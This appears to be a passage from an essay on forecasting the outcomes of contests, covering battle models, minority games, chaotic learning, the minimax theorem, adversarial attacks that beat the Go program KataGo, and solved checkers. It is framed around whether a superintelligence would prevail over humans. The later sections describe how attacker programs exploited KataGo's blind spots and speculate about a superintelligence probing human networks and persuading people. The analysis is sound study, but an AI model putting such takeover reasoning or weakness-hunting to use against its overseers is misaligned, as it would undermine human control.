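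Biddle's evidence includes battles whose outcomes are hard to explain by the size of each side. In March 1918 the German army broke through British lines after years of deadlock, although it only slightly outnumbered the Allies on the Western Front as a whole. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, the British attacked a much weaker German force in Normandy with over a thousand tanks and massive air support, but failed to break through defenses that the Germans had arranged in depth. Biddle also uses computer simulations of a one-sided tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War, in which American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and posted lookouts. He chose his historical cases because they were hard to explain with rival theories, so they show that skill can overcome an advantage in numbers, but not how often this happens.

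Under the square law, cover can let the smaller side win. Suppose the 70 soldiers in the earlier example find cover that cuts the rate at which each of their 100 enemies hits them to 40 percent of what it was, while they shoot as well as before. The quantity that decides the battle is now 0.4 × 100² − 70², or −900, so the 70 win with √900, or 30, soldiers left.

Defenders of Lanchester-type models can answer Biddle with this calculation. Stymfal reports that Engel recommended choosing the equation to suit the type of battle, then adjusting the effectiveness figures for factors such as defensive positions. Bracken similarly multiplied losses by a factor that depended on which side was defending. On this view, cover changes the values of a and b but is not a reason to reject the equations. Hartley and Helmbold more cautiously hold that the square law may suit some battles but that nobody should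 use it as a general model of war.

The defenders are right about the mathematics, but their answer makes forecasting harder. A forecaster can count soldiers before a battle, but she has to estimate how well they will hide and shoot, and at Kursk the circumstances of the fighting explained far more than the number of soldiers did. Biddle's theory has much the same difficulty, because an army's use of cover is easy to assess after a battle but much harder to predict from training and exercises.

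Each side's effectiveness can also change during the fight. Troops losing men to aimed fire spread out or dig in, which lowers the enemy's hit rate, and the enemy then looks for a way to flush them out. If the same opponents meet again, each can use what it learned from the last battle.

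## Games in which players learn each other's patterns

In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur published a forecasting problem named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. People enjoy an evening there only if fewer than 60 percent of the regulars turn up, and everyone has to decide at the same time whether to go. A forecast of an empty or packed bar would be wrong if everyone believed it, because they would all go if they expected it to be empty and stay at home if they expected it to be packed.

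A *strategic response* is a change in behaviour in response to what the other side does or is expected to do. It can invalidate a forecast that was correct when made.

### One round with five players

Challet and Zhang simplified Arthur's problem into the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997). An odd number of players each choose side A or side B without consulting one another. Everyone on the smaller side wins a point, and the others get nothing.

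The players know only which side won each of the last M rounds. If M is 2, there are four possible histories: AA, AB, BA and BB. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each history. Each player starts with a few strategies picked at random. After every round, each strategy that would have chosen the winning side gains a point, whether or not its owner used it. Players always use their highest-scoring strategy and toss a coin to break ties.

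Suppose five players have two strategies each, and the last two winners were A and then B. For that history, their strategies give these choices, with each strategy's points in brackets:

| Player | First strategy | Second strategy | Player's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A (5) | B (5) | A, by coin toss |
| Bob | A (6) | A (3) | A |
| Cara | B (7) | A (4) | B |
| Dan | A (2) | B (4) | B |
| Eve | A (6) | B (3) | A |

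Three players choose A and two choose B, so Cara and Dan win. Every strategy that gave B gains a point, which puts Ann's second strategy ahead by 6 to 5. If the same history comes up again and the scores are otherwise unchanged, Ann will choose B because she has correctly learned that it won last time. Her switch will give B three players and make it lose.

### When the past stops predicting the winner

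The behaviour of a large game depends mainly on one ratio, the number of possible histories divided by the number of players:

α = 2ᴹ / N.

In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated 101 players with two strategies each. Some players won more than half the time when they remembered six or more rounds, but none did when they remembered five or fewer. The ratio of possible histories to players is 0.63 for six rounds and 0.32 for five. In *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, Challet and Marsili used larger populations and put the dividing line at a ratio of about 0.34.

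Challet and Marsili measured how well the histories predict the winner. For each history, they took the difference between the two sides' shares of wins. They squared these differences, averaged them over all the histories and took the square root. If one side wins 60 percent of the time after every history, the result is 0.2. The measure is above zero when α is above 0.34, and zero when α is at or below 0.34. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition, a term they also use for water freezing.

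The predictability comes from players like Bob, whose two strategies give the same choice for a particular history. With random strategies, about half the players are in his position for any one history. Their fixed choices usually favour one side slightly, which gives the other side a better chance of winning. Players whose two strategies differ move towards the side that has been winning, which reduces its advantage. If there are few players relative to the number of histories, they can't remove every bias, because a strategy that suits one history may be wrong for another. With enough players, the bias disappears completely.

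*From Minority Games to real markets* suggests that financial markets stay close to this dividing line because traders keep joining as long as there is a pattern worth exploiting. That would explain why profitable patterns are hard to detect. But the minority game leaves out most of what moves prices, so its results don't test whether real markets behave this way.

The players remove only the patterns they can see. Savit and colleagues examined a game in which 101 players remembered the last four rounds. The two sides were equally likely to win after each of the 16 possible four-round histories, but not after the 32 possible five-round histories. Someone who remembered one more round than everyone else could therefore have predicted the winner better than chance, at least until enough other players did the same.

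Challet and Zhang tested unequal players by giving 1,001 players memories of between one and ten rounds. Those with longer memories won more often on average, although memories beyond about six rounds brought little further benefit. In another version, they regularly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best, sometimes with a slightly longer or shorter memory. The average memory rose in an "arms race" and then levelled off. Part of the best predictor's advantage in this game comes from the other players being worse at predicting it.

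### The size of the crowds

If 1,001 players all tossed coins, the number choosing A would typically differ from half by about 16, which is half the square root of 1,001. The same formula gives the typical fluctuation in the number of gas molecules in one half of a box. Savit and colleagues found much larger fluctuations when α was below the dividing line, because the players kept moving to the same side together.

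They explain this by following one history through the game. When it first comes up, the strategies have no relevant record, so the players split almost evenly. Suppose A wins. Every strategy that gives A for this history gains a point. The next time the history comes up, a player will choose B only if both of her strategies give B, which is true of about one player in four. Around 750 of the 1,001 players choose A, and they all lose. The strategies that give B then gain a point, which levels the scores, so the third split is nearly even.

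In this idealized pattern, about 370 players win in an average round, compared with about 488 if they all tossed coins. An outsider who noticed that the players tend to reverse their last response to a history could win by betting against them. Challet and Marsili observed the same reversals in their own simulations.

The players cannot predict the next winner from the recent history, but a physicist can still predict roughly how large the crowds will be. The ratio σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the number of players on side A, depends almost entirely on α. For example, 101 players who remember six rounds and 201 who remember seven have nearly the same α, so the standard deviation should be about 41 percent higher in the larger game. If the number of players quadruples and their memories stay the same, the standard deviation doubles when α stays well above the dividing line and quadruples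 when α stays below it. The crowds are smallest near the line, where the players coordinate better than they would by tossing coins, even though they do not try to.

Even this forecast is less reliable below the line. Savit and colleagues found that crowd sizes varied considerably between runs, depending on which players received which strategies. The strategies' starting scores also matter. *Physics and Complexity* (2012) describes this as a loss of ergodicity, meaning that a long average over one game no longer shows what would have happened in another.

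Challet and Zhang also tried rewarding smaller winning groups more. As with coins, counting arrangements predicts that near-even splits will be the most common. In their simulation, uneven splits were more common, with one peak on each side of the middle. They wrote that the players "manage to defy entropy". However, they had also shortened the players' memory to four rounds, from eight in the run that produced a single peak. Shorter memories worsen the crowding that Savit and colleagues later explained, so the new rewards may not have been the only cause of the two peaks.

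### Five people in a laboratory

In *A Laboratory Experiment on the Minority Game* (Bottazzi, 2003), fixed groups of five people played the game for 100 rounds. The experimenters varied how much of the game's history players could see and how much they knew about one another's choices.

At most two of the five players can win a round, and an average of 1.56 win if everyone tosses a coin. In *Coordination and self-organization in minority games* (Bottazzi and Devetag, 2002), players did better than this on average in every version of the experiment. Knowing exactly what the others had chosen didn't help them significantly, although *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (Devetag, 2007) found that seeing more past rounds seemed to help.

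People's choices were more closely related to their own past choices than to which side had just won. Such habits can help a group. If two people always choose A and two always choose B, two people will win every round whatever the fifth person does, but the fifth will never win.

The experiment doesn't test whether people show the crowding seen in the simulations. Even if the players remember only one round, α is 2/5, or 0.4, which is already above the dividing line, and the transition is sharp only for large populations.

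### Chaos in rock–paper–scissors

Two players and three moves are enough to produce a different kind of unpredictability. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, modelled rock–paper–scissors players who gradually do more of whatever has been working. If xᵢ is how often a player uses move i, it changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (average score of move i − the player's average score).

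Both averages are calculated against the opponent's current habits. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, paper scores 0.25 on average, rock scores 0 and scissors scores −0.25. The player will start using more paper and less scissors. Her opponent will then find that scissors works better than before, and his habits will change in turn.

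In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the players' habits keep cycling in regular patterns and never settle at playing each move a third of the time. Sato and colleagues found chaos when one player won a little from the other on every tie. They compare this to two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, with an audience that prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show news, the one with the better news programme gets more viewers.

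In one set of simulations, the first player earned half a point for each tie and always started by playing rock half the time. When she started by playing paper 1 to 4 percent of the time, the players' habits changed chaotically, but at 5 percent they changed regularly. In the most chaotic case, a small difference in the starting habits doubled about every 11 units of the model's time. Regular starting points lie arbitrarily close to any chaotic one, so an observer generally can't tell in advance which kind a game has.

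These equations have the same mathematical structure as the laws of mechanics, and they obey Liouville's theorem, as a gas does. But four numbers describe both players' habits, while a gas requires six for every molecule, so there is no overwhelming majority of states for the players to end up in.

Their average score is nevertheless fixed, for a reason that has nothing to do with counting. If we multiply together the three frequencies for each player, the product of all six never changes. None of them can therefore fall to zero. Dividing the learning equation by xᵢ gives

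d(log xᵢ)/dt = average score of move i − the player's average score.

Since log xᵢ stays within limits, its average rate of change over a long time must be zero. So each of the three moves would have earned the player, in the long run, exactly what she actually earned. The three moves can earn the same amount only if her opponent's long-run frequencies are one third each. Her average score is therefore the same as if he had played each move a third of the time from the start, which is zero in the ordinary game and one sixth of a point per round when ties are worth half a point to her.

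Sato and colleagues also found irregular motion in games where one player's gain was not always the other's loss. In these games, the players spent longer and longer stretches on a single move before switching. In one version, the lengths of these stretches varied irregularly.

If a player's habits change in a regular cycle, an opponent who notices the cycle can anticipate her next change and profit from it. Chaotic habits are harder to exploit. Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will therefore either settle at the equal mix or become chaotic.

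Real people show patterns in rock-paper-scissors. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, paired people at random within a group and found that the group's choices moved in persistent cycles. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) considers how two people could make each other less predictable. If one plays too much rock, the other may respond with paper, which encourages the first to play scissors. The bias moves from one choice to the next and may partly cancel out.

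### Games with fifty moves

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied two players with 50 possible moves each. They filled in the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed while the players learned. Each player gives every move i a score Qᵢ for how well it has done, and chooses it with probability

xᵢ = exp(βQᵢ) / Σₖ exp(βQₖ).

This is the Boltzmann distribution again, with Qᵢ in place of minus the energy and β in place of 1/kT. A high β makes players favour whatever has done slightly better. After each step, they update the scores:

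new Qᵢ = (1 − λ) × old Qᵢ + average payoff of move i against the opponent's current mix.

Here λ is how quickly the players forget. If λ is 0.01, a result from 100 steps ago still has about 37 percent of its original weight.

Whether the players settle down depends on the ratio of λ to β and on the correlation between their payoffs, which is −1 when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss and 0 when their payoffs are unrelated. Players with short memories usually settled into fixed habits if their interests were directly opposed. Those with long memories and unrelated payoffs usually didn't, and their play often became chaotic. The most complex chaos appeared when memories were long and the correlation was about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer couldn't explain why. In the most chaotic example they illustrate, a player could go for long periods with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² of choosing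 a particular move, then suddenly favour it.

An observer can sometimes predict a simple chaotic system by finding a similar past moment and assuming that events will unfold the same way. If many quantities vary at once, the observer will almost never find a close match. Galla and Farmer conjecture that this makes some games impossible to learn, whatever method the players use. If so, a more intelligent player would find no patterns in her opponent's past moves, although she might still understand the game better.

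Galla and Farmer used methods from statistical mechanics, developed for disordered materials, to calculate where the boundary between settling and not settling should lie for games with very many moves. Their simulations roughly agreed. A forecaster can therefore predict whether the players of a typical random game will settle without knowing its 5,000 payoffs, but she can't use this method to predict what they will play next. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the calculation to more players and found that the region in which play settles shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows.

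How often real people learn chaotically is less clear. Galla and Farmer estimate from earlier experiments that λ/β is about 0.03 for human players, which could put them in the chaotic region when the players' interests aren't directly opposed. But those experiments used games with only a few moves, and the figure varied widely from one experiment to another. People or circumstances also set the payoffs in real games, so a typical random game may be a poor guide to any real one.

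### The minimax theorem

In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with two players and a finite number of moves has a value, v, which each side can guarantee on average by choosing its moves at random with the right probabilities. Let Aᵢⱼ be the first player's payoff when she plays move i and her opponent plays move j, and let x and y be the probabilities that they give to their moves. The minimax theorem states that

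maxₓ min_y Σᵢⱼ xᵢAᵢⱼyⱼ = min_y maxₓ Σᵢⱼ xᵢAᵢⱼyⱼ = v.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee herself if her opponent knows her probabilities and responds as well as possible. The middle is the least he can hold her to if she knows his. The two are equal by the theorem, so neither player loses anything by revealing the probabilities, as long as each actual move stays secret until both have chosen.

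Ordinary rock–paper–scissors has a value of zero. A player who chooses at random, playing each move a third of the time, wins, loses and ties equally often on average against any move, so no opponent, however intelligent, can expect to do better than break even against her. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes this as the only strategy guaranteed to avoid exploitation, and adds that people are poor at producing random sequences. A player could use a die to choose her moves instead.

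It might look as though counting gives the right answer here, since the best strategy treats all three moves equally. It does so only because the payoffs are symmetrical. Suppose a win with rock is worth 2 points instead of 1, and the loser pays them. The optimal strategy is now to play paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Someone who still treats the three moves equally will lose to an opponent who always plays rock:

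| Opponent always plays | Average score with equal thirds | Average score with the optimal mix |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1/3 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | 1/3 | 0 |

The moves and their number are the same as before, but the probabilities that guarantee the value have changed.

A player who doesn't know the optimal mix can still secure the game's value, v, in the long run if she learns in a way that shrinks her *regret* per round to zero. Her regret is how much more she would have earned by playing the best single move in every round. Whatever mixture of moves her opponent has used, at least one move would have averaged v or more against it, so her average score can't stay below v as her regret per round vanishes.

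One suitable method is to increase the probability of moves that have done well and reduce it for the others, in small steps. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the player chooses the step size to suit the length of the game, a standard result shows that her expected regret over T rounds with n moves is at most √(2T ln n). For 10,000 rounds of rock–paper–scissors, this limit is 148 points, or about 0.015 a round, even against an opponent who knows her method.

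Other ways of learning give no such protection. Suppose a player always chooses the move that would have beaten her opponent's last one. After he plays rock, she plays paper, so he plays scissors. She then plays rock, so he plays paper. He can win every round after the first, even though she is learning from experience and the value of the game is still zero.

The average can also be predictable when the result is bad for everyone. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the El Farol problem in which a very large population repeatedly chooses between two options, such as roads, that get worse as more people use them. They proved that if one road suffers more from traffic than the other and everyone adapts fast enough, the number of people on each road changes chaotically. They also proved that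 the long-run average on each road is exactly what it would be if everyone had settled down.

Suppose total travel time is lowest when 30 percent of drivers take the first road. If the share alternates between 10 and 50 percent, the average is still 30 percent. But in the model that Bielawski and colleagues use, total travel time is 19 percent higher than if the share had stayed at 30 percent, because more drivers are on each road when it is crowded. The minimax theorem gives drivers no guarantee against this because the game isn't zero-sum. A forecaster who predicted the average share correctly but ignored how much it varied would underestimate the average travel time.

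### Forecasts that survive being announced

One way to test a forecast about a contest is to imagine telling it to the players. If everyone in the minority game hears and believes that B will win the next round, they will all want to choose B, but B can win only if most of them don't. If they hear that each side will win about half of the next thousand rounds, they have no reason to change what they do. The forecast that an optimal rock–paper–scissors player will break even also holds after it is announced, because nothing her opponent does can change it.

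The minimax theorem also applies to chess, because chess is a finite zero-sum game. Perfect play by both sides must lead to a particular result, but Galla and Farmer point out that nobody knows what perfect play is, because chess has roughly 10⁴⁷ possible positions. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict that Kasparov will beat a beginner. A beginner who somehow knew the perfect strategy would get at least the result that perfect play guarantees, even against him.

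Wars fit the theorem less closely. They aren't zero-sum, since both sides can end up worse off, and a side that loses badly may not get another round to recover its average.

The forecast that Kasparov will beat the beginner holds even if both players hear it, because she wouldn't know how to use it. That could change if she had time to study his games, or could practise against him as often as she liked.

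## Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to control more of the board and can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, and programs have improved a great deal since. KataGo, a very strong program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself.

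Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program against KataGo. It beats KataGo almost every time but still loses to human amateurs. Similarly, a beginner who could practise against Kasparov as often as she liked might find a way to beat him without becoming good at chess.

### Practice against a frozen program

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before choosing a move, KataGo uses the network to look ahead through possible continuations. Programmers measure how much it looks ahead in "visits", roughly the number of positions explored. KataGo usually plays better with more visits.

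Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network so that it would not learn from its games, then trained an attacking program against it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had access to the network's output for any position but not to its weights. The attacker began by playing at random against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

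Wang and colleagues' first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing while it was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

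They repeated the training against the patched program, and this time the attacker found a flaw in how KataGo plays. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 99 percent, often until one move before it loses the ring. This attacker also beats KataGo without the patch:

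| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No looking ahead | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and most amateurs beat the attacker. A single rating can't represent such a cycle. Wang and colleagues were looking for one because it shows that the attacker is exploiting a particular weakness rather than simply playing better Go.

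People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

### Attempts at a defence

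David Wu, who created KataGo, responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that already contained a ring, beginning in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for longer against the new networks, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

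Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's defence on later networks and tried two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. In the other, they built a Go program around a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, in case the weakness came from KataGo's older design. They then trained new attackers against every defended program.

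| Defended program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | not given | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's short training explains the last figure. All the attackers in the table use rings, which differ in size and in what they enclose. Another attacker exploits a weakness that involves no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched further.

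The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had trained against. A new attacker trained without the intermediate versions beat it 81 percent of the time at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The extra training also weakened KataGo, since the original version won 66 percent of its games against the nine-round version at equal visits.

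According to Tseng and colleagues, human amateurs can stop these attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger.

In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested why KataGo didn't learn this. He guesses that the network counts a group's liberties, the empty points next to its stones, with a simple rule that passes information from stone to stone. On a ring, information could travel all the way round, so the network might count the same points twice. Wu thinks a rule like this would be right in more than 99.9 percent of cases, so training would do little to correct it. He was over 70 percent confident that the cause was a combination of the type of network and how rarely rings appeared in KataGo's practice games. The transformer's losses are evidence against blaming the network type, and Tseng and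 colleagues consider self-play a likelier cause. In self-play, a program may never face an opponent that builds rings.

### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. He started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Before the match, he told reporters he had asked for it because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). In the first game, KataGo's second move was so unusual that Shin said it wasted a month of preparation. He thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point.

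The press accounts describe Shin winning by ordinary play. He followed a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake in the second game, then split a large group of KataGo's stones, and in the third he concentrated on holding territory. Pelrine gave his opponent nine stones and won with the ring, whereas a much stronger player needed to receive two to win by playing well. (They didn't face the same network, so the comparison is rough.)

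Before Shin's match, experts were uncertain about the size of the gap. Some analysts thought even six stones might be needed, and many experts would have called a single win a success, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). But three games are weak evidence, because a player with a 30 percent chance of winning each game would win at least two of three about 22 percent of the time. Shin himself would not claim he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

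Before his match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo said that AlphaGo-era programs could fall for clever moves but that "now you have to meet it with skill", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*. In 2024, however, anyone who knew which moves to play could still beat KataGo without that skill. His claim may be truer now, because KataGo has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says in *Transformers are here* that they give significantly stronger analysis. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against the ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues did defeat a transformer, but it had barely one percent as much training as KataGo's May 2024 network, so its losses don't settle how the new networks would do.

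### Almost all positions, or every reply

A rule that works in 99.9 percent of cases is excellent if the cases come up at random. Suppose a program misplays one position in a million and makes 150 decisions in a game. If its positions were drawn at random, it would meet a bad one in about one game in 6,700, and the chance of seeing none in 1,000 games would be 86 percent. But an opponent who knows how to reach a bad position can produce one in every game, even though the program and its record up to then are the same.

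The forecast that ice in a glass will melt is typical, meaning that it is true of almost all microstates. The exceptions don't matter because nothing in the glass selects them, but they would matter if someone could select them. Hahn did this with spins, using a pulse to put them into one of the rare arrangements that return to order.

In a contest, the opponent has a reason to look for exceptions. We can write the two kinds of forecast like this:

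- Ice: the share of microstates x from which the ice fails to melt is close to zero.
- A guaranteed win: strategy s beats reply y, for every y the opponent could make.

The forecast about the ice cube allows for rare exceptions, but a guaranteed win can't have any. Calculating how rare exceptions are can't show that there are none, so the ice cube analogy can't establish that a win is guaranteed.

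However, a forecaster doesn't usually need a guarantee. A winning reply doesn't hurt the stronger side if the opponent can't find it in time or can't carry it out. People had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses before their attackers did. Until then, "KataGo will beat you" was a very good forecast for any human, even though the ring weakness was there all along. The forecast only had to hold against the replies that opponents could find, and in 2022 they gained a better way to find them.

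### A proof that covers every reply

Checkers is one of the games with a strategy proven never to lose to any opponent, with either colour. After nearly two decades of work, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that such a strategy exists and that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

The checkers proof combines two calculations. Researchers worked backwards from the end of the game to find the correct result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the start for lines of play that reach those positions. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ of the game's about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, or one in five million.

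So few positions are enough because the strategy needs only one good answer to each possible move by the opponent. Suppose each player has eight possible moves at every turn and makes five of them. There are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible sequences. To show that White can draw, we need to check every choice by Black but only one answer by White each time, which leaves 8⁵, or 32,768, sequences. The proof can leave out most positions and still cover every reply by Black, however unusual, because the positions it leaves out can't arise if White follows the strategy.

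In checkers, even the records of the strongest players did not rule out a losing line that nobody had found yet. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. By 1996 Chinook, a program that Schaeffer and colleagues built to challenge him, was much stronger than any human.

Even this proof depends on computers having worked correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results and had some independently verified. They add that an error 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the overall result. This supports the claim that checkers is a draw more than it supports the strategy, because an opponent might still be able to exploit a wrong entry by steering the game towards it.

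The proof also guarantees less than the forecast about superintelligence claims. It guarantees at least a draw, but if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof may not show how to win. To predict that the program will beat a particular person, we still need to know how often that person makes such mistakes. The proof also covers only legal moves, so it doesn't apply to an opponent who unplugs the computer.

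Larger games have no such proof. Chess has roughly the square of the number of positions in checkers, and Go has around 10¹⁷². The minimax theorem implies that an unbeatable strategy exists for a game like Go with the right handicap, but KataGo doesn't play it. Wang and colleagues assumed that the program must have weaknesses. In a war, there is no complete list of replies to check.

### What the attackers were allowed

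A defender of the superintelligence forecast can object that KataGo's opponents had unusual advantages. They had an exact copy of KataGo and could lose to it as often as they liked without consequence. The successful ring attacker trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single high-end graphics processor. People fighting a superintelligence might have no copy to train against and might not survive their first mistake.

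This is a good reason not to expect a winning trick in a single unrehearsed contest, but attackers don't always need a copy of their opponent. Pelrine learned the ring from games against one KataGo network and used it successfully against Leela Zero, a separately trained program, even when Leela Zero searched 100,000 positions a move. The attacking program did much worse without further training, but it still won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against another program, ELF OpenGo, which is remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs.

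Success against a weaker system may not carry over to a stronger one. When Wang and colleagues tested attackers trained against an early version of KataGo on later versions, the attackers did poorly. People who found weaknesses in today's AI systems would therefore have some reason to look for the same ones in a superintelligence, but little reason to rely on them. The Go experiments don't show how far such weaknesses carry over between systems that differ much more in ability.

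KataGo was also unable to learn during a match. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, and the side that had trained most recently usually had the advantage. They suggest a defence that keeps updating the program while attackers are trying to learn its weaknesses, but didn't test one.

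Such a defence could well work. A human amateur needs to hear about the ring only once, and a superintelligence as Yudkowsky and Soares define it would presumably learn from a warning at least as well. KataGo doesn't come close to that definition. It was far better than people at Go on average but not at every part of the game, and nobody noticed the exception for three years. A system also has to survive its losses to learn from them. KataGo often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring, when it was too late to prevent the loss.

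I think the most serious objection is that the stronger side can search for weaknesses too. A computer discovered the ring after people had missed it. A superintelligence might search human defences in the same way, looking for a flaw in a computer network or a person it could persuade, and nobody has proved that those defences would stop every attack. The Go results are therefore no evidence that the weaker side will win, but they do weaken confidence in any defence, including ours, that has faced only ordinary opponents.

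None of these experiments measured how well an attacker can search for weaknesses in an opponent that it can't copy and that is also searching for weaknesses in the attacker. The attackers knew every rule of the game and practised on a perfect copy of a frozen program. An AI planning a conflict would have to practise on models of people and institutions, and it might not be able to check the models' accuracy without acting. Real defenders would also respond to early attacks, as Wu did when he changed KataGo's training.
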